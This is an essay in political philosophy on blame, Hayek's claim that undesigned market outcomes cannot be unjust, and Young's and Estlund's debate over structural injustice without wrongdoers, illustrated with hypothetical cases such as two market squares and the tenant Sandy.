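Philosophers have also asked what blame achieves, and their answers imply different things about failures that nobody present could have prevented. Miranda Fricker thinks the basic point of blame is to bring the wrongdoer and the injured party to a shared understanding of the wrong, typically through remorse. A nurse who lied to a patient might come to see the lie as the patient does. But blaming her for the missing beds would not bring her to a new understanding, since she already agrees that the shortage was terrible.

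Victoria McGeer emphasizes that other people's expectations support, or *scaffold*, our sensitivity to moral reasons. Treating someone as able to respond to criticism helps to make them able. McGeer (2014) also reads Strawson's defence of our practices as openly consequentialist, meaning that it justifies them by their effects, while Watson reads him as a non-consequentialist. Strawson insisted that an account which mentions only social utility leaves out something vital, but this is compatible with utility being part of the justification.

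Other philosophers think of blame as protest. The injured person refuses to accept that it was all right to treat her that way. Protest can serve a purpose even if the wrongdoer never listens. Leventi considers protest as an alternative to blame for victims who suffer repeated wrongs in a relationship they cannot leave. Ciurria wants us to use blame itself to identify what people contribute to oppression and to take a stand against it.

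David Shoemaker and Manuel Vargas's signalling theory holds that blame shows other people that the blamer is committed to a norm. This signal is credible partly because blaming can leave the blamer worse off. R. Jay Wallace makes the stronger claim that blame expresses a commitment to morality in a way that no other response could, so we would lose something important if we gave it up. One objection is that some forms of moral sadness can express the same commitment.

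None of these purposes can by itself settle whether a particular person deserves blame. Dismissing the night nurse might convince the public that the clinic is committed to its patients and make her colleagues more careful, but it would still be unjust. Defenders of such theories can answer that the purpose explains the practice of blame as a whole, including its rules about excuses, and that blaming innocent people would soon ruin the practice. This is a good answer, but it means that blaming someone publicly requires the same evidence as any other accusation, even when the blame would be useful.

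### Criticism that does not pass sentence

Zheng thinks that philosophers have modelled moral criticism too closely on courts, where breaking a standard justifies a penalty. She borrows an alternative from education. A driving examiner makes a *summative* assessment, which determines whether the learner gets a licence. An instructor gives *formative* feedback, which points out mistakes so that the learner can improve. Summative moral criticism assesses people and may expose them to sanctions, so the critic needs to be confident that they acted wrongly and were responsible. Even then, she may have to hold back if she does the same thing herself. A critic can offer formative criticism without meeting any of these conditions.

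Zheng gives an example from August Wilson's play *Fences*. Bono knows that his friend Troy is having an affair, and keeps telling him that his wife, Rose, is a good woman who loves him. Troy complains that Bono is saying he doesn't measure up. Bono won't say that, only that he doesn't want to see Troy "mess up". On Zheng's reading, Bono would have been justified in blaming Troy but chose to respond differently.

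Formative criticism suits ideals because nobody fully achieves them. A professor cannot tutor every student individually, redesign every course for each new class and accept every invitation to serve on a committee, but she can keep working towards being a good professor. Zheng therefore says that for ideals, "ought implies can" becomes "ought implies can strive towards". Zheng applies this idea to *structural wrongs*, her term for ordinary acts that do harm only as part of an unjust system. For example, a professor's research leave may depend on badly paid temporary lecturers who cover her classes. Blaming her seems out of place, because she did not create that system and would not end it by staying at work. But a colleague can still offer formative criticism, for instance by asking whether she has heard about the lecturers' rally.

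This considerably weakens the inability argument, because a limit that puts an ideal out of reach usually still leaves some options closer to it than others. The nurse could not admit fourteen people, but she could call other hospitals for the four she sent home. The principle does require such a difference between options. If every available option is equally far from the ideal, feedback can't help people choose a better one, although it might still remind them what they care about.

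Zheng considers several objections. One is that friendly reminders sound condescending between equals. She replies that the critic need not claim superior knowledge, and compares the exchange to scholars commenting on each other's drafts. Another is that blame and shame may mobilize people against injustice more effectively. She accepts blaming identifiable people for egregious acts, but warns that effective denunciations can exceed what their targets deserve, especially when they condemn whole classes of people. A third objection, which she calls formidable, is that victims should not have to offer helpful feedback to political enemies who want the injustice to continue. She concedes that victims may have a special standing to blame, but thinks even justified punishment should come with some way for offenders to reform.

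Another difficulty is that Zheng's ideals apply to everybody. If even someone who does everything humanly possible remains open to formative criticism, we cannot tell from the criticism how badly a person has behaved. The clinic's board might be content with a reminder that it should strive for more beds. Zheng partly answers this by holding that greater power weakens structural constraints and makes blame more likely to be deserved. The board had more power over the number of beds than anyone on the night shift, so before the families agree to treat the closure as something to improve on, they can reasonably ask what the board knew when it closed the ward.

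## Hayek's argument that market outcomes cannot be unjust

When a weaver loses her living because customers switch to cheaper cloth, no one has decided that she should lose it. Friedrich Hayek thought it therefore makes no sense to call her loss an injustice. She has nobody to question, unlike the families of the clinic's patients, who can question the board that decided to close the ward. Hayek (1982) makes this version of the wrong-subject argument in *The Mirage of Social Justice* (first published in 1976), the second of the three volumes of *Law, Legislation and Liberty*.

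Hayek explains in the preface that he first planned a more modest argument, that people would never agree on what social justice requires and that enforcing any version of it would make the market unworkable. Then he tried to build the best case he could for social justice, and decided that the phrase had no meaning.

### Order that nobody designed

Hayek's argument depends on his theory of *spontaneous order*. A spontaneous order is a pattern that forms when many elements each follow rules in responding to their own surroundings, without anyone arranging the whole. He contrasts it with an organization, such as an army, where someone assigns the places. One of his examples of spontaneous order is the school experiment in which iron filings on a sheet of paper form chains above a magnet. We can predict the general shape of the chains but not where each one will lie, because that depends on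 the weight and position of every filing and on the roughness of the paper.

Prices coordinate much of what people do in a market. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* quotes Hayek's example of tin. If a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal, the price rises and other users economize, without needing to know which happened. Hayek thought no planner could replace this process, because the relevant facts are scattered among millions of people.

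An order can be spontaneous even if people made its rules deliberately. A legislature might write all of contract law, for example, without knowing who will trade what with whom. Hayek accepts that people who can change the rules can influence the general character of the resulting order, though not its details.

### The argument and what it leaves alone

The premises of Hayek's version of the wrong-subject argument are that only human conduct and the rules that govern it can be just or unjust, and that nobody designed the distribution of income in a market. He calls it a "category mistake" to apply "just" to anything other than actions and their rules. Later, he considers the objection that we may be able to recognize cases of social injustice without being able to define social justice. He answers that "social justice" is nonsense, like "a moral stone", and that no test could identify such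 cases, because nobody commits the supposed injustice and no rules of individual conduct could guarantee everyone the right share.

Hayek compares the market to a game of skill and luck. We can insist that nobody cheats, but it would be nonsensical to demand a just result. Market rewards therefore cannot be just either, so Hayek's argument does not support a rich man's claim that he deserves his market income. Hayek regretted that popular writers such as Horatio Alger had defended free enterprise by claiming that it regularly rewards the deserving. In his example, a man who supplies matches to millions earns $200,000 a year, while one who supplies great wisdom to a few thousand people earns $20,000. This difference in income does not show that the first man is worth more to society.

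Hayek's argument is compatible with many moral judgments. Traders and organizations, including governments, can act unjustly. Hayek thinks that "social justice" does have a meaning in a command economy, where an authority assigns jobs and pay. He also says that a state of affairs nobody can change may still be good or bad. He objects only to calling the weaver's ruin unjust, so even if his argument succeeds completely, it is not a mistake to call the ruin terrible.

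### Whether only conduct and its rules can be just

In a passage from *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the philosopher John Rawls says that the natural distribution of advantages is neither just nor unjust, but that the way institutions deal with it can be either. The encyclopedia offers a Hayekian reply that a cleft palate is bad but not unjust, so a surgeon who repairs one is making an improvement, not correcting an injustice. That seems right about the palate, but Rawls was talking about institutions. A school that refuses to admit children with cleft palates treats them unjustly, even though the cleft palate itself is not an injustice. Hayek has no reason to disagree, because an admissions policy is a rule governing conduct.

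Hayek believed that he and Rawls agreed. He quoted a 1963 passage in which Rawls says that it is a mistake to pick out particular distributions as just. Principles of justice, he says, set constraints on institutions, and if institutions meet them, we may accept the resulting distribution as just, "or at least not unjust". Hayek said that this was more or less what he had been arguing, and regretted only that Rawls used the term "social justice". The political theorist Jacob Levy, in *Social Injustice and Spontaneous Orders*, suggests that Hayek may have known Rawls's work of the 1960s better than the later book. The principles in that book refer partly to how a society's worst-off members fare, so the disagreement was probably larger than Hayek thought.

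The passage that Hayek endorsed also weakens his comparison with the stone. If the institutions that produced a distribution can make it just, as the passage allows, then they could also make it unjust, whereas a stone's history cannot make it moral or immoral.

In *Hayekian Social Justice*, Kevin Vallier builds a theory on this passage. He reads Hayek as rejecting what he calls *local* social justice, which judges particular economic outcomes, but accepting *holistic* social justice, which judges the rules of the whole order. Vallier then proposes a Hayekian principle that a society should have the general rules that we can predict will maximize average utility (roughly, well-being) while keeping everyone above some minimum. Because Hayek opposed rebuilding a society's rules from scratch, people would use the principle to criticize existing rules one at a time.

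Hayek would have disliked the name, and he might have said that a guaranteed minimum is humane or useful without being a matter of justice. But Vallier's reading fits the text better than the slogan about the stone does, since Hayek says that the design of political institutions unquestionably raises a genuine problem of justice. A minimum income that everyone can claim under the same rule also avoids one of Hayek's main worries. As Levy describes it, Hayek seems to have thought that pursuing social justice meant redistributing money after the event to particular people or interest groups, with everyone competing for a share.

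### Whether an undesigned outcome is nobody's responsibility

Hayek's account of injustice does not require a designer, so his argument needs more than the fact that nobody designs a market's distribution of income. He says that a state of affairs can be unjust if we hold someone responsible for bringing it about "or allowing it to come about". Elsewhere he says that A's having much and B's having little cannot be unjust if this is not "the intended or foreseen result of somebody's action". He therefore has to show that nobody both foresaw the outcome and could have prevented it, which makes his argument more dependent on the inability argument than it first appears.

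Hayek's theory of spontaneous order makes it hard to show that market outcomes are unforeseeable, because it allows us to predict general patterns. Nobody could have known that a particular weaver would lose her living in March, but if only guild members may sell cloth, anyone can predict that outsiders will sell little of it.

Hayek also describes keeping the market's rules as a decision. He says we "consent to retain, and agree to enforce" them because they have greatly improved everyone's chances, although some people will fail through no fault of their own. This is a serious reason to keep the rules, but people can dispute it. They can argue, for instance, that different rules would improve the chances of the poorest more, and such a dispute would make no sense if there were nothing to judge.

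Hayek's defenders reply that critics exaggerate how much anyone can control. John Tomasi has argued that people can construct whole systems of rules, so we can ask whether a system is just. Martin, in *The Mantle of Justice*, answers that this misunderstands the state, which is one network of organizations inside society and entangled with its customs, not a designer standing outside it. He adds that no identifiable person or group causes a market's distribution. This is a good reply to anyone who blames the legislature for the entire pattern of incomes, but a weaker one to a complaint about a single rule, which requires only that somebody could have changed that rule.

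### Two market squares

Suppose two towns each have a square with room for twenty stalls and thirty traders who want one. In the first town, traders once settled a quarrel by drawing lots, and they have drawn lots every market day since. In the second, people got into the habit of leaving a regular trader's place free for him, and this became a rule that whoever had a place last week has it this week. Nobody designed either rule, and neither mentions anyone by name.

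In each square, ten traders have to go without a stall every market day, whatever the rule. Over fifty market days, each trader in the first town can expect a stall on about 33. In the second town, twenty traders have a stall on all fifty days and ten newcomers never have one. This happens even if no trader cheats or has anything against newcomers.

Hayek's argument works well in the first town. A trader there has a one-in-three chance of going without on any given day, so the chance of going without five days in a row is 1 in 243. If this happens to Tom, he has had bad luck, and it would be odd to ask who wronged him. The same is true of a cheesemonger in either town whose customers develop a taste for fish.

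The ten newcomers in the second town have a different complaint, because anyone who knows the rule can predict which traders will go without. Suppose a committee runs the square, and a newcomer called Ruth asks it to change the rule. The committee then knows what the rule does, and if it keeps the rule, it allows the exclusion to continue. It may have good reasons, since customers like to find a stall where they found it last week, and a trader with a secure place may invest more in her stock. The committee could answer Ruth with those reasons, but it could not fairly call her complaint meaningless.

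Hayek's own theory gives Ruth some support. In his first volume he says law that grows out of custom can be unjust, probably most often because members of one class developed it. For example, nearly all the judges in disputes between masters and servants, or landlords and tenants, came from the same class as the masters and landlords. He thought legislators might have to correct such law, and that they should announce the new rule before enforcing it so as not to upset reasonable expectations. If the regular traders have always settled the second town's quarrels over places, the town's rule closely resembles his examples.

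Economists sympathetic to Hayek have raised this kind of case. In *Is Social Justice a Mirage?*, Haeffele and Storr say that a thorough critique of social justice must address the claim that rules can produce injustice when they predictably favour some groups over others. Their later article, *Beyond Hayekian Equality* (2023), starts from Hayek's view that equality of general rules is the only kind of equality compatible with liberty. That equality may not be enough, since the second town's rule applies to all thirty traders in the same words and still shuts out ten. Geloso and Magness urge classical liberals to be more sympathetic to reducing disparities between groups when these come from barriers that protect established interests. They count among the barriers the stories that make such rules hard to replace. In the second town, one such story might be that the regulars built the market.

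Levy thinks Hayek was right about the core of justice, which in its oldest sense means giving people what they are due, as when someone pays a debt or keeps a contract. But Levy also thinks the theory of spontaneous order makes social justice harder to rule out. The second town suggests why. Every trader there may behave well on every market day, and the newcomers will still have no stalls. If separate acts can produce a pattern that nobody intended, we cannot judge the pattern by checking the acts one by one.

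### De Jasay's stricter view

Anthony de Jasay, in *Justice as Something Else*, complains that nearly all current theories of distribution replace justice with ideas such as fairness, impartiality or reciprocity. According to Levy, he calls it a category mistake to treat justice as a matter of social choice when it has traditionally been a quality of individual acts. The Adam Smith Institute's *Justice vs. social justice* quotes his argument that justice allows redress only after someone has broken a rule, and that a claim for redistribution is "simply a good try" because it rests on no rule.

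If the rules are the ones a community already follows, Ruth has no case, because nobody broke the rule about places. That position is consistent, but it implies that a servant under the old law had no case either, if his master obeyed it. De Jasay could reply that the old law and the custom of the square both violate some deeper rule, perhaps one against stopping peaceful people from trading. But then Ruth can appeal to that rule too.

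Hayek could not easily adopt de Jasay's defence. De Jasay thinks Kant set the precedent for replacing justice with something else when he identified justice with universalizability, meaning whether a rule could apply to everyone. Hayek himself uses a test of this kind to decide whether rules are just.

A milder defence of Hayek is that Ruth should call the rule unjust, not the distribution of stalls. This distinction affects the remedy. If the rule is at fault, the committee should change it for everyone, whereas a complaint about the distribution might lead it to give stalls to whichever traders complain loudest. Still, many people who call a market unjust are probably complaining about its rules, and Hayek's argument gives us no reason to call that complaint nonsense.

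### What kind of mistake Hayek found

Of the four complaints people make when they speak of a "category error", invalid inference best fits Hayek's argument. He says we are right to notice that market rewards follow no recognizable principle of justice, but we go wrong in concluding that they are unjust and that somebody is to blame. People do draw this bad inference from a true observation. Tom would be drawing it if he decided, after five blank draws, that somebody must have wronged him.

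Hayek concludes that a distribution nobody designed cannot be unjust, but this follows only if the rules behind it are just or nobody could have changed them.

There is a real category mistake close to the one Hayek alleges. He points out that the word "distribution" suggests a person who hands out shares, and says that society has become a "new deity" to which people complain. Someone who pictures society as such a person makes the same kind of mistake as Ryle's visitor, who expected the university to be one more building. But a person can call a market's rules unjust without picturing society this way. Ruth, for example, knows who sits on the committee.

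Hayek also believed that no market could survive a government's attempt to impose a pattern of rewards. He supported public money for schooling but warned that fully equal opportunity would require the government to control everything that affects anyone's prospects. He may be right, and that would be a good reason not to pursue some kinds of equality, but it would not show that the terms for them are meaningless.

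Hayek claimed less about meaning in the preface than his remark about the stone suggests. He wrote that he could not positively demonstrate anything, and that his task was to put the burden of proof on people who use the term. Ruth can meet that burden because she can name the rule, its predictable effect and the committee that could change it. Her case would be harder to make if there were no committee and the rule were a custom kept up by thousands of traders, none of whom could end it alone.

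## Injustice without a wrongdoer

Ruth, the newcomer shut out of the market square, could name a rule and the committee that kept it. Sandy, in Young's (2003) *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, can name neither. She is a single mother living in a run-down apartment building that a developer has bought and plans to turn into condominiums. She commutes more than three hours a day to her job as a sales clerk in a suburban mall, so she looks for a flat near the mall. An agent goes out of his way to help, but most homes there are single-family houses, and the few flats are very expensive. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. Sandy spends her savings on the down payment for a car and finds a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes' drive from work. Then she learns that the landlord requires a deposit of three months' rent, which she can no longer afford. She and her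 two children may become homeless.

Young thinks that Sandy suffers an injustice, even though nobody Sandy deals with has treated her badly by the usual standards. Landlords are allowed to sell their buildings, and most ask for a deposit.

### Neither bad luck nor a crime

Young first denies that Sandy is to blame for her trouble, since she has a steady job and follows the rules. In her last book, *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Young accepted that Sandy might have trained for a better job before having children. *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Barry and Ferracioli, 2013) explains that Young thought this had little bearing on the injustice, because the question is whether anyone should be in such a vulnerable position. Sandy's history may explain why she is the one without a home, just as Ann's slowness explained why Ann was the one without a chair.

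Sandy's trouble also differs from bad luck, such as a lightning strike, because it is predictable. Anyone can predict a shortage of decent cheap homes in a city with a healthy market economy and little non-profit housing. Markets, planning, land-use rules and finance produce that shortage when they work normally. Sandy's trouble isn't a crime either, because it arises from people following accepted norms rather than breaking them.

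Predictability and social causes are not enough to make a loss unjust, however. Hurricane seasons are predictable too, and a cheesemonger whose customers start buying fish instead suffers a socially caused loss but not an injustice. Young's book defines structural injustice more narrowly. It exists when social processes put large groups under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while the same processes give others power over them or a wide range of opportunities. Sandy's case fits this definition, unlike the cheesemonger's. But the definition doesn't explain why such a condition is wrong as well as very bad. In the lecture, Young says she will assume Sandy's condition is unjust.

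### Liability and political responsibility

Young calls the usual way of assigning responsibility the *liability model*. Under this model, we look back at a harm, identify the agents whose voluntary and informed acts caused it, and blame them or make them pay. Finding a culprit usually clears the other suspects. Young thinks law and morality need this model, and she would apply it to landlords who let their buildings decay. But under it, nobody is responsible for the general housing shortage. Well-off professionals who buy renovated flats in the city centre help to displace tenants like Sandy, yet no one can trace the sale of her building to any particular purchase.

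For such cases Young proposes *political responsibility*, which she later called the social connection model. People whose actions help to sustain an unjust process share a responsibility to work with others to change it. This responsibility implies no blame. It requires looking at the past only to understand how the process works, and it leaves people considerable discretion about what to do. Even Sandy shares it, because she wants to live in the suburbs partly because people generally think them more comfortable than the city. When enough people act on that belief, city neighbourhoods lose residents and money, which makes the belief true.

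Young offers four criteria for how much each person should do. In the lecture, they are *connection* to the process, *power* over it, *privilege* gained from it and *interest* in changing it. In the book, she replaces connection with the ability to act together with others. In Sandy's city, the head of the zoning board has power, homeowners whose property gains value have privilege, and tenants can act together through their association. Sandy has the strongest interest in change, and Young thinks people in her position should often take the lead because they best understand how a proposed remedy would affect them.

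The criteria can conflict. The homeowner who gains most from the shortage has little interest in ending it, while Sandy has a strong interest but hardly any spare time or money. Young doesn't say how to weigh one criterion against another, so it is hard to tell when someone has done enough.

Barry and Ferracioli doubt that the new model is necessary. They argue that Young defines liability too narrowly by requiring that the harm would have been absent or smaller without the person's act. If Alice and Helen each light a fire big enough to burn down Tony's house, and the fires join, both are liable, although either fire alone would have burned it down. One purchase of a flat isn't enough to cause the harm by itself, but some legal theorists count an act as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm. A purchase could meet that test. Barry and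 Ferracioli also distinguish liability to blame from liability to bear costs. A city could therefore tax buyers of expensive flats to pay for cheap ones without blaming the buyers.

Young also had a practical reason for avoiding blame. She argued that accused people become defensive and blame others, which makes it harder for them to work together. Barry and Ferracioli reply that campaigners mobilized ordinary shoppers against sweatshops partly by blaming companies such as Nike. Both observations seem plausible, and the effect of blame may depend on whether a campaign blames the same people it is trying to persuade. Campaigners who blamed Nike asked relatively little of its customers, but a campaign that blamed homeowners for the housing shortage would need many of their votes.

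### Whether neglect becomes blameworthy

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the preface to Young's book, objected that political responsibility cannot remain free of blame for long. As Erck summarizes her reasoning in *Taking responsibility responsibly*, saying that a person has a responsibility to work on a social problem means that if she does not, she has done something wrong and others may blame her for it. Young had written that people who fail to keep watch over their institutions fail in their responsibility, "even though we have committed no crime and should not be blamed." Estlund finds that passage puzzling and is inclined to agree with Nussbaum.

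Barry and Ferracioli add that Young's model would disregard past failures. Someone who could easily help now has less reason to do so if nobody will hold a failure to help against him in twenty years. It also seems unfair to make countries that managed their money well pay more for reform because another country wasted its own on military projects. Robert Goodin and Barry repeated the point about motivation in 2021. Gentile (2024) reports in *Structural injustice in contemporary political theory* that they also argued Young's reasons for not holding people responsible for the past would apply equally to the future. This second argument seems weaker. A homeowner may not know which tenant her purchase displaced, but she can still know that purchases like hers displace tenants, which is enough to give her a reason to support reform.

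Young held that we may criticize people who do nothing, but should not blame them. This makes sense if, as Zheng argues, feedback is a form of criticism that is not blame. But a zoning board member who has understood the shortage for twenty years, and has voted against every remedy to protect the value of her own house, seems to deserve more than feedback.

A defender could also say that political responsibility always concerns the present, just as "tomorrow" always refers to the next day. They could then consistently say that the board member had a responsibility last year and that nobody should now hold her conduct last year against her. This removes any contradiction, but it does not explain why we should want a kind of responsibility that lapses with each passing day.

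A better reply is that responsibility as Young describes it is so open-ended that neglect is hard to identify. A tenant who spends her evenings campaigning about schools instead of housing hasn't obviously neglected anything. The duty may also require some study, since Erck argues that people who set out to remedy an injustice must first consider rival explanations of its causes. Otherwise they might sincerely campaign for a measure that makes the shortage worse. These points imply that blame should be rare and cautious, but it can still be right. Young could accept Nussbaum's objection and still say that nobody was to blame for the shortage when it arose, and that people become blameworthy only if they knew about it, could have helped and did not.

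But accepting the objection would not explain why the shortage was unjust to begin with. Estlund calls this the "unjust already" problem. Suppose people in Sandy's city first learn of the shortage on Monday, and by Friday some of them have neglected their duty to help. Their neglect is wrong, but Young believes Sandy's situation was already unjust on Monday.

### Estlund's dilemma

The puzzle is older than Young's work. In October 1971 *The New York Times* reported that a synod of Catholic bishops was moving towards counting the "structural" injustice of social institutions as sin. Pope John Paul II later accepted the idea but traced all such sin back to individuals, because he held that a structure "is not in itself the subject of moral acts." His view closely resembles the premise of the wrong-subject argument, but he did not use it to deny that structures can be sinful.

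Estlund's 2024 paper in *Ethics*, quoted in Collins's *Rage Against the Machine*, presents what he calls the reach/grievance dilemma. If injustice requires culprits, it doesn't reach many cases that people want it to cover, such as large gaps in outcomes between races, sexes and classes that nobody's culpable conduct fully explains. If injustice doesn't require culprits, it reaches those cases, but it is unclear why anyone should feel resentment or indignation about them. Writers such as Young and Haslanger hold what Estlund calls the *hybrid view*, that a structure can wrong people even when no individual does. They therefore need to explain what the victims are entitled to resent.

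Estlund's main argument against a purely structural wrong uses a hurricane. His 2020 draft gives it in roughly these steps:

1. If a natural event could produce a pattern, then the pattern alone does not warrant resentment or indignation.
2. A natural event could produce any social pattern that we can describe without mentioning its causes.
3. A structural injustice does warrant resentment or indignation.
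4. So no injustice consists in a social pattern alone.

Repeated hurricanes could ruin some people in a region financially and spare others, which would satisfy the part of Young's definition about unequal deprivation. Domination could also arise without human wrongdoing. On Philip Pettit's influential account, people are dominated when someone else has the power to interfere in their affairs with impunity. Estlund imagines a town called Plainville, where the police deter strong residents from mugging weak ones until a hurricane puts the police out of action for several years. The weak are then dominated, even if nobody mugs them, and they have no one to resent for it.

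The argument does not assume that every wrong has a culprit, so it does not beg the question against Young. It succeeds against anyone who thinks that an unequal pattern is a wrong whatever its cause, but Young thought the cause mattered. She said that people's actions and institutions produced Sandy's trouble, which made it unlike losing her house to a hurricane. Estlund can still ask what a social cause adds if nobody involved is culpable.

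One answer comes from the philosopher Rainer Forst, who thinks justice requires every member of a society to have an equal say in justifying its basic arrangements to the others. Unlike a storm, the people who enforce rules of property and eviction against Sandy arguably owe her a justification. Estlund replies that we would first have to show that an arrangement is a way some people treat others. This is easy to show for an eviction, which a court orders and officers carry out. It is much harder to show for what Young calls unjust, the whole pattern of rents and wages that left Sandy unable to pay.

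Collins also discusses an example without a hurricane, taken from the published paper. A patient will die unless surgeons slice him open and patch him up today. Dr Slice can only slice and Dr Patch can only patch. Neither is willing to do his part, and each has the other's unwillingness as an excuse, since he could not save the patient alone. The patient dies, although together they could have saved him.

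The surgeons are in the same position as the hundred homeowners who all opposed cheaper housing. In Estlund's story, both surgeons refuse because they are racists and the patient is Black. The patient's family can resent those attitudes, which Estlund's draft counts as culpable, but resenting a doctor's racism is not quite the same as resenting him for letting someone die. If Slice had offered to operate and Patch had refused, the family would have a much clearer complaint against Patch. Their complaint should not be weaker overall because both surgeons were unwilling, which is a reason to think that we can sometimes hold two people jointly at fault for something neither could have prevented alone. But this works because there are only two surgeons and they could easily have talked to each other, unlike the thousands of people whose choices produced Sandy's shortage.

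### How far individual blame reaches

Estlund says we should look harder for culprits before concluding that there are wrongs without them. He thinks Young and Haslanger tend to stop too early, after showing only that nobody was malicious. People can also be culpable for carelessness or for failing to act. A wrong can have a culprit even if the culprit has since died. If a builder ignored the safety code fifty years ago and the building collapses today, he wronged the people inside it, even if he is no longer alive to blame. Much present racial inequality can be traced to past racists in this way.

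Young clears the owner, the landlord and the agent of wrongdoing, but Estlund asks whether officials, voters, past lawmakers and lobbyists did wrong. Barry and Ferracioli are more definite, arguing that Sandy's predicament results largely from bad decisions by political leaders and their supporters, who could have spent more on social housing or passed laws to stop investors leaving homes empty.

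This search will probably find someone at fault in many real cases, but perhaps not in enough of them. Lawmakers may have passed a zoning rule for good reasons, unable to foresee its effect on rents forty years later. Estlund admits that Young's method of clearing the landlord could also clear people who later failed to fix the problem, since they may not have known what to change or may have faced burdens that nobody was obliged to bear. The dilemma returns if even one convincing case of injustice has no culprit.

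Another way out is to deny that structural injustice must warrant resentment. Plato treated an unjust society as malformed, somewhat as a dull knife is a bad knife. Estlund considers this option consistent, but he says it would require people angry about structural racism to treat part of their anger as misplaced. He also notes that Rawls thought a society's basic structure could be morally wrong without any wrongful individual conduct, so the problem affects much of political philosophy besides Young's work. On this view, even if nobody had wronged Sandy, people could still judge the housing system badly arranged and have a duty to change it. Such judgments would be moral evaluations without grievance, and nothing in Estlund's argument makes them a category mistake.

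### Anger at a structure

Collins defends the anger itself. She thinks Estlund wrongly treats a structure as a state of affairs separable from its causes. On her reading of Young and Haslanger, a structure is a lasting object made of people in relation to one another, as a machine is made of connected parts. It persists when individuals leave, as long as enough people fill its roles. People constitute the structure, as clay constitutes a statue, rather than merely causing it. She adds that the surgeons' case may not be a structural injustice, because their racism might have nothing to do with their social positions. It would count only if their roles steered them towards refusing and so made them less culpable.

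Collins then argues that anger is warranted when it serves the point of blame, which on various theories is to improve people's moral understanding, to protest, or to show commitment to a norm. A structure cannot understand or respond to anything, but she distinguishes the *target* of anger from its *audience*. A woman can direct her anger at patriarchy while the people who keep it going hear it and change how they act. Contributing to the structure does not make them culprits, because almost every option open to them helps reproduce it to some extent. They can also answer for it, as a head of state can apologize for a wrong the state committed centuries ago.

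Anger can be useful without being warranted. Collins anticipates this objection and says that she counts only effects that belong to the point of blame. But blame can serve its point even when the target doesn't deserve it, as with the night nurse, so serving that point isn't enough to make blame warranted. Collins also requires that the target be made of agents and have its bad features because of what those agents do, a condition she uses to exclude hurricanes.

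A traffic jam seems to meet that condition. It consists of drivers in relation to one another, it can last for hours while individual cars come and go, and the way people drive keeps it going. Shouting about it might even make some drivers more considerate. Yet resenting the jam, rather than a driver who blocks the junction, seems as mistaken as resenting a stone. Collins could reply that a jam has no roles with power or authority attached to them. This is true, and it suggests that her account needs a further condition. Patriarchy and white supremacy, her main examples, include shared ideas about whose interests matter less, and people act on those ideas. Resentment makes some sense there, because it is normally a response to being treated as if one mattered less. A housing market can leave Sandy homeless even if no one thinks her interests matter less.

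The comparison with a head of state has a similar limit. A head of state can apologize for a state because the state has procedures that authorize someone to speak for it. The housing market has no such procedures, so nobody can apologize on its behalf.

Collins also proposes, more modestly, that even if structures cannot warrant resentment, they may warrant contempt or disapproval. These attitudes respond to something like bad character, which structures can have because they contain cultures and ideologies. This seems right, but many victims would want more than a justification for disapproving.

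Finally, she asks why philosophers should design a test for warranted anger around individual wrongdoers and then fault structures for failing it, when they could count anger at structures among the central cases. In a 2025 talk, Estlund questions whether these cases should count as central. He proposes that structural wrongs seem wrong because they closely resemble the effects of wrongdoing. In Sandy's city, for instance, owners and developers gain while tenants lose, as we would expect if somebody had rigged the rules in the owners' favour, so people ask who benefits and look for a culprit. Estlund compares this impression to feeling in danger on a ledge that one knows to be safe. The comparison favours his view, because the walker already knows that the ledge is safe, whereas it is still in dispute whether Sandy was wronged. But he claims only that the impression does not by itself show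 that there was a wrong. If he is right, defenders of the hybrid view need an argument that does not rest on how such cases seem to people.

### Sorting limits from choices

The political theorist Maeve McKeown proposes a more practical division. In *pure* structural injustice, the harm is an unintended result of many people's actions, and no agent has the power to end it. In *avoidable* structural injustice, powerful agents could change the situation but fail to. In *deliberate* structural injustice, powerful agents keep the injustice going because they benefit from it. The same shortage of homes could be any of these, depending on facts that Young's story leaves out.

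| Kind | What might be true in Sandy's city | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | No council, agency or company could end the shortage, and nobody foresaw it | Regret, and a shared duty to find a remedy |
| Avoidable | The council knows it could build enough cheap homes at a bearable cost, and does not | Blame for the council |
| Deliberate | Large landlords lobby against new building because scarcity raises their rents | Blame and resentment towards the landlords |

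Only pure structural injustice can fairly be described as something nobody could have avoided, and even then the description may stop being true. If tenants, builders and voters organize, they may acquire a power to end the shortage that none of them had separately, and Young holds that they have a political responsibility to attempt this. McKeown agrees with Young that ordinary participants are not culpable, because, as Collins reports, she thinks they have too little "elbow room" to act differently. She uses her division of structural injustice into kinds to direct blame towards agents who have more room to act.

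McKeown's division does not solve Estlund's problem. Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the injustice in structural injustice?*, agrees that an account of structural injustice should include power, but objects that McKeown leaves unclear what makes a structure unjust. This objection is most serious for pure structural injustice, because the other two kinds have someone to blame.

The kinds are also hard to tell apart in practice. A council might have been able to build homes only by closing schools, and a landlord who lobbies against new building may sincerely think that it would overload the roads. Council budgets, lobbying records and comparisons with other places would help to distinguish such cases. Young observes that many European countries do more than the United States to offset the failures of the housing market, but that other rich countries still have many people like Sandy. This suggests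 that American governments could have avoided part of the shortage, though perhaps not all of it.

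## Organizations and staff who say the system left no choice

Unlike a housing market, a city council or a company has officers who can answer Sandy's questions and minutes that record its decisions. People in organizations still say that the system left them no choice. A nurse may say this about her hospital, and the hospital's directors may say it about their funders or competitors.

### When an organization is an agent

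The car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, and almost two hundred people died. An official inquiry found that the ferry's operator had very bad safety standards, but no individual was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. The philosopher Christian List observes in *Group Responsibility* (2019) that the authorities in effect treated the disaster as bad luck. He thinks some organizations can be responsible in their own right.

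List builds on earlier work with Philip Pettit. On his account, we can hold something responsible if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a moral agent, which means that it acts on beliefs and goals, can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, and can let those judgments guide it.
2. It has the information it needs to assess its choices, or reasonable access to it.
3. It has enough freedom and control over its choices.

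List thinks even a thermostat acts on beliefs and goals in a very simple way. The capacity for moral judgment is much rarer. A ferry company might have it if, for example, a safety committee could decide that a sailing was too dangerous and stop it. A crowd of pedestrians caught in a freak stampede has no such procedures, and List thinks nobody is responsible for the injuries if no one was careless.

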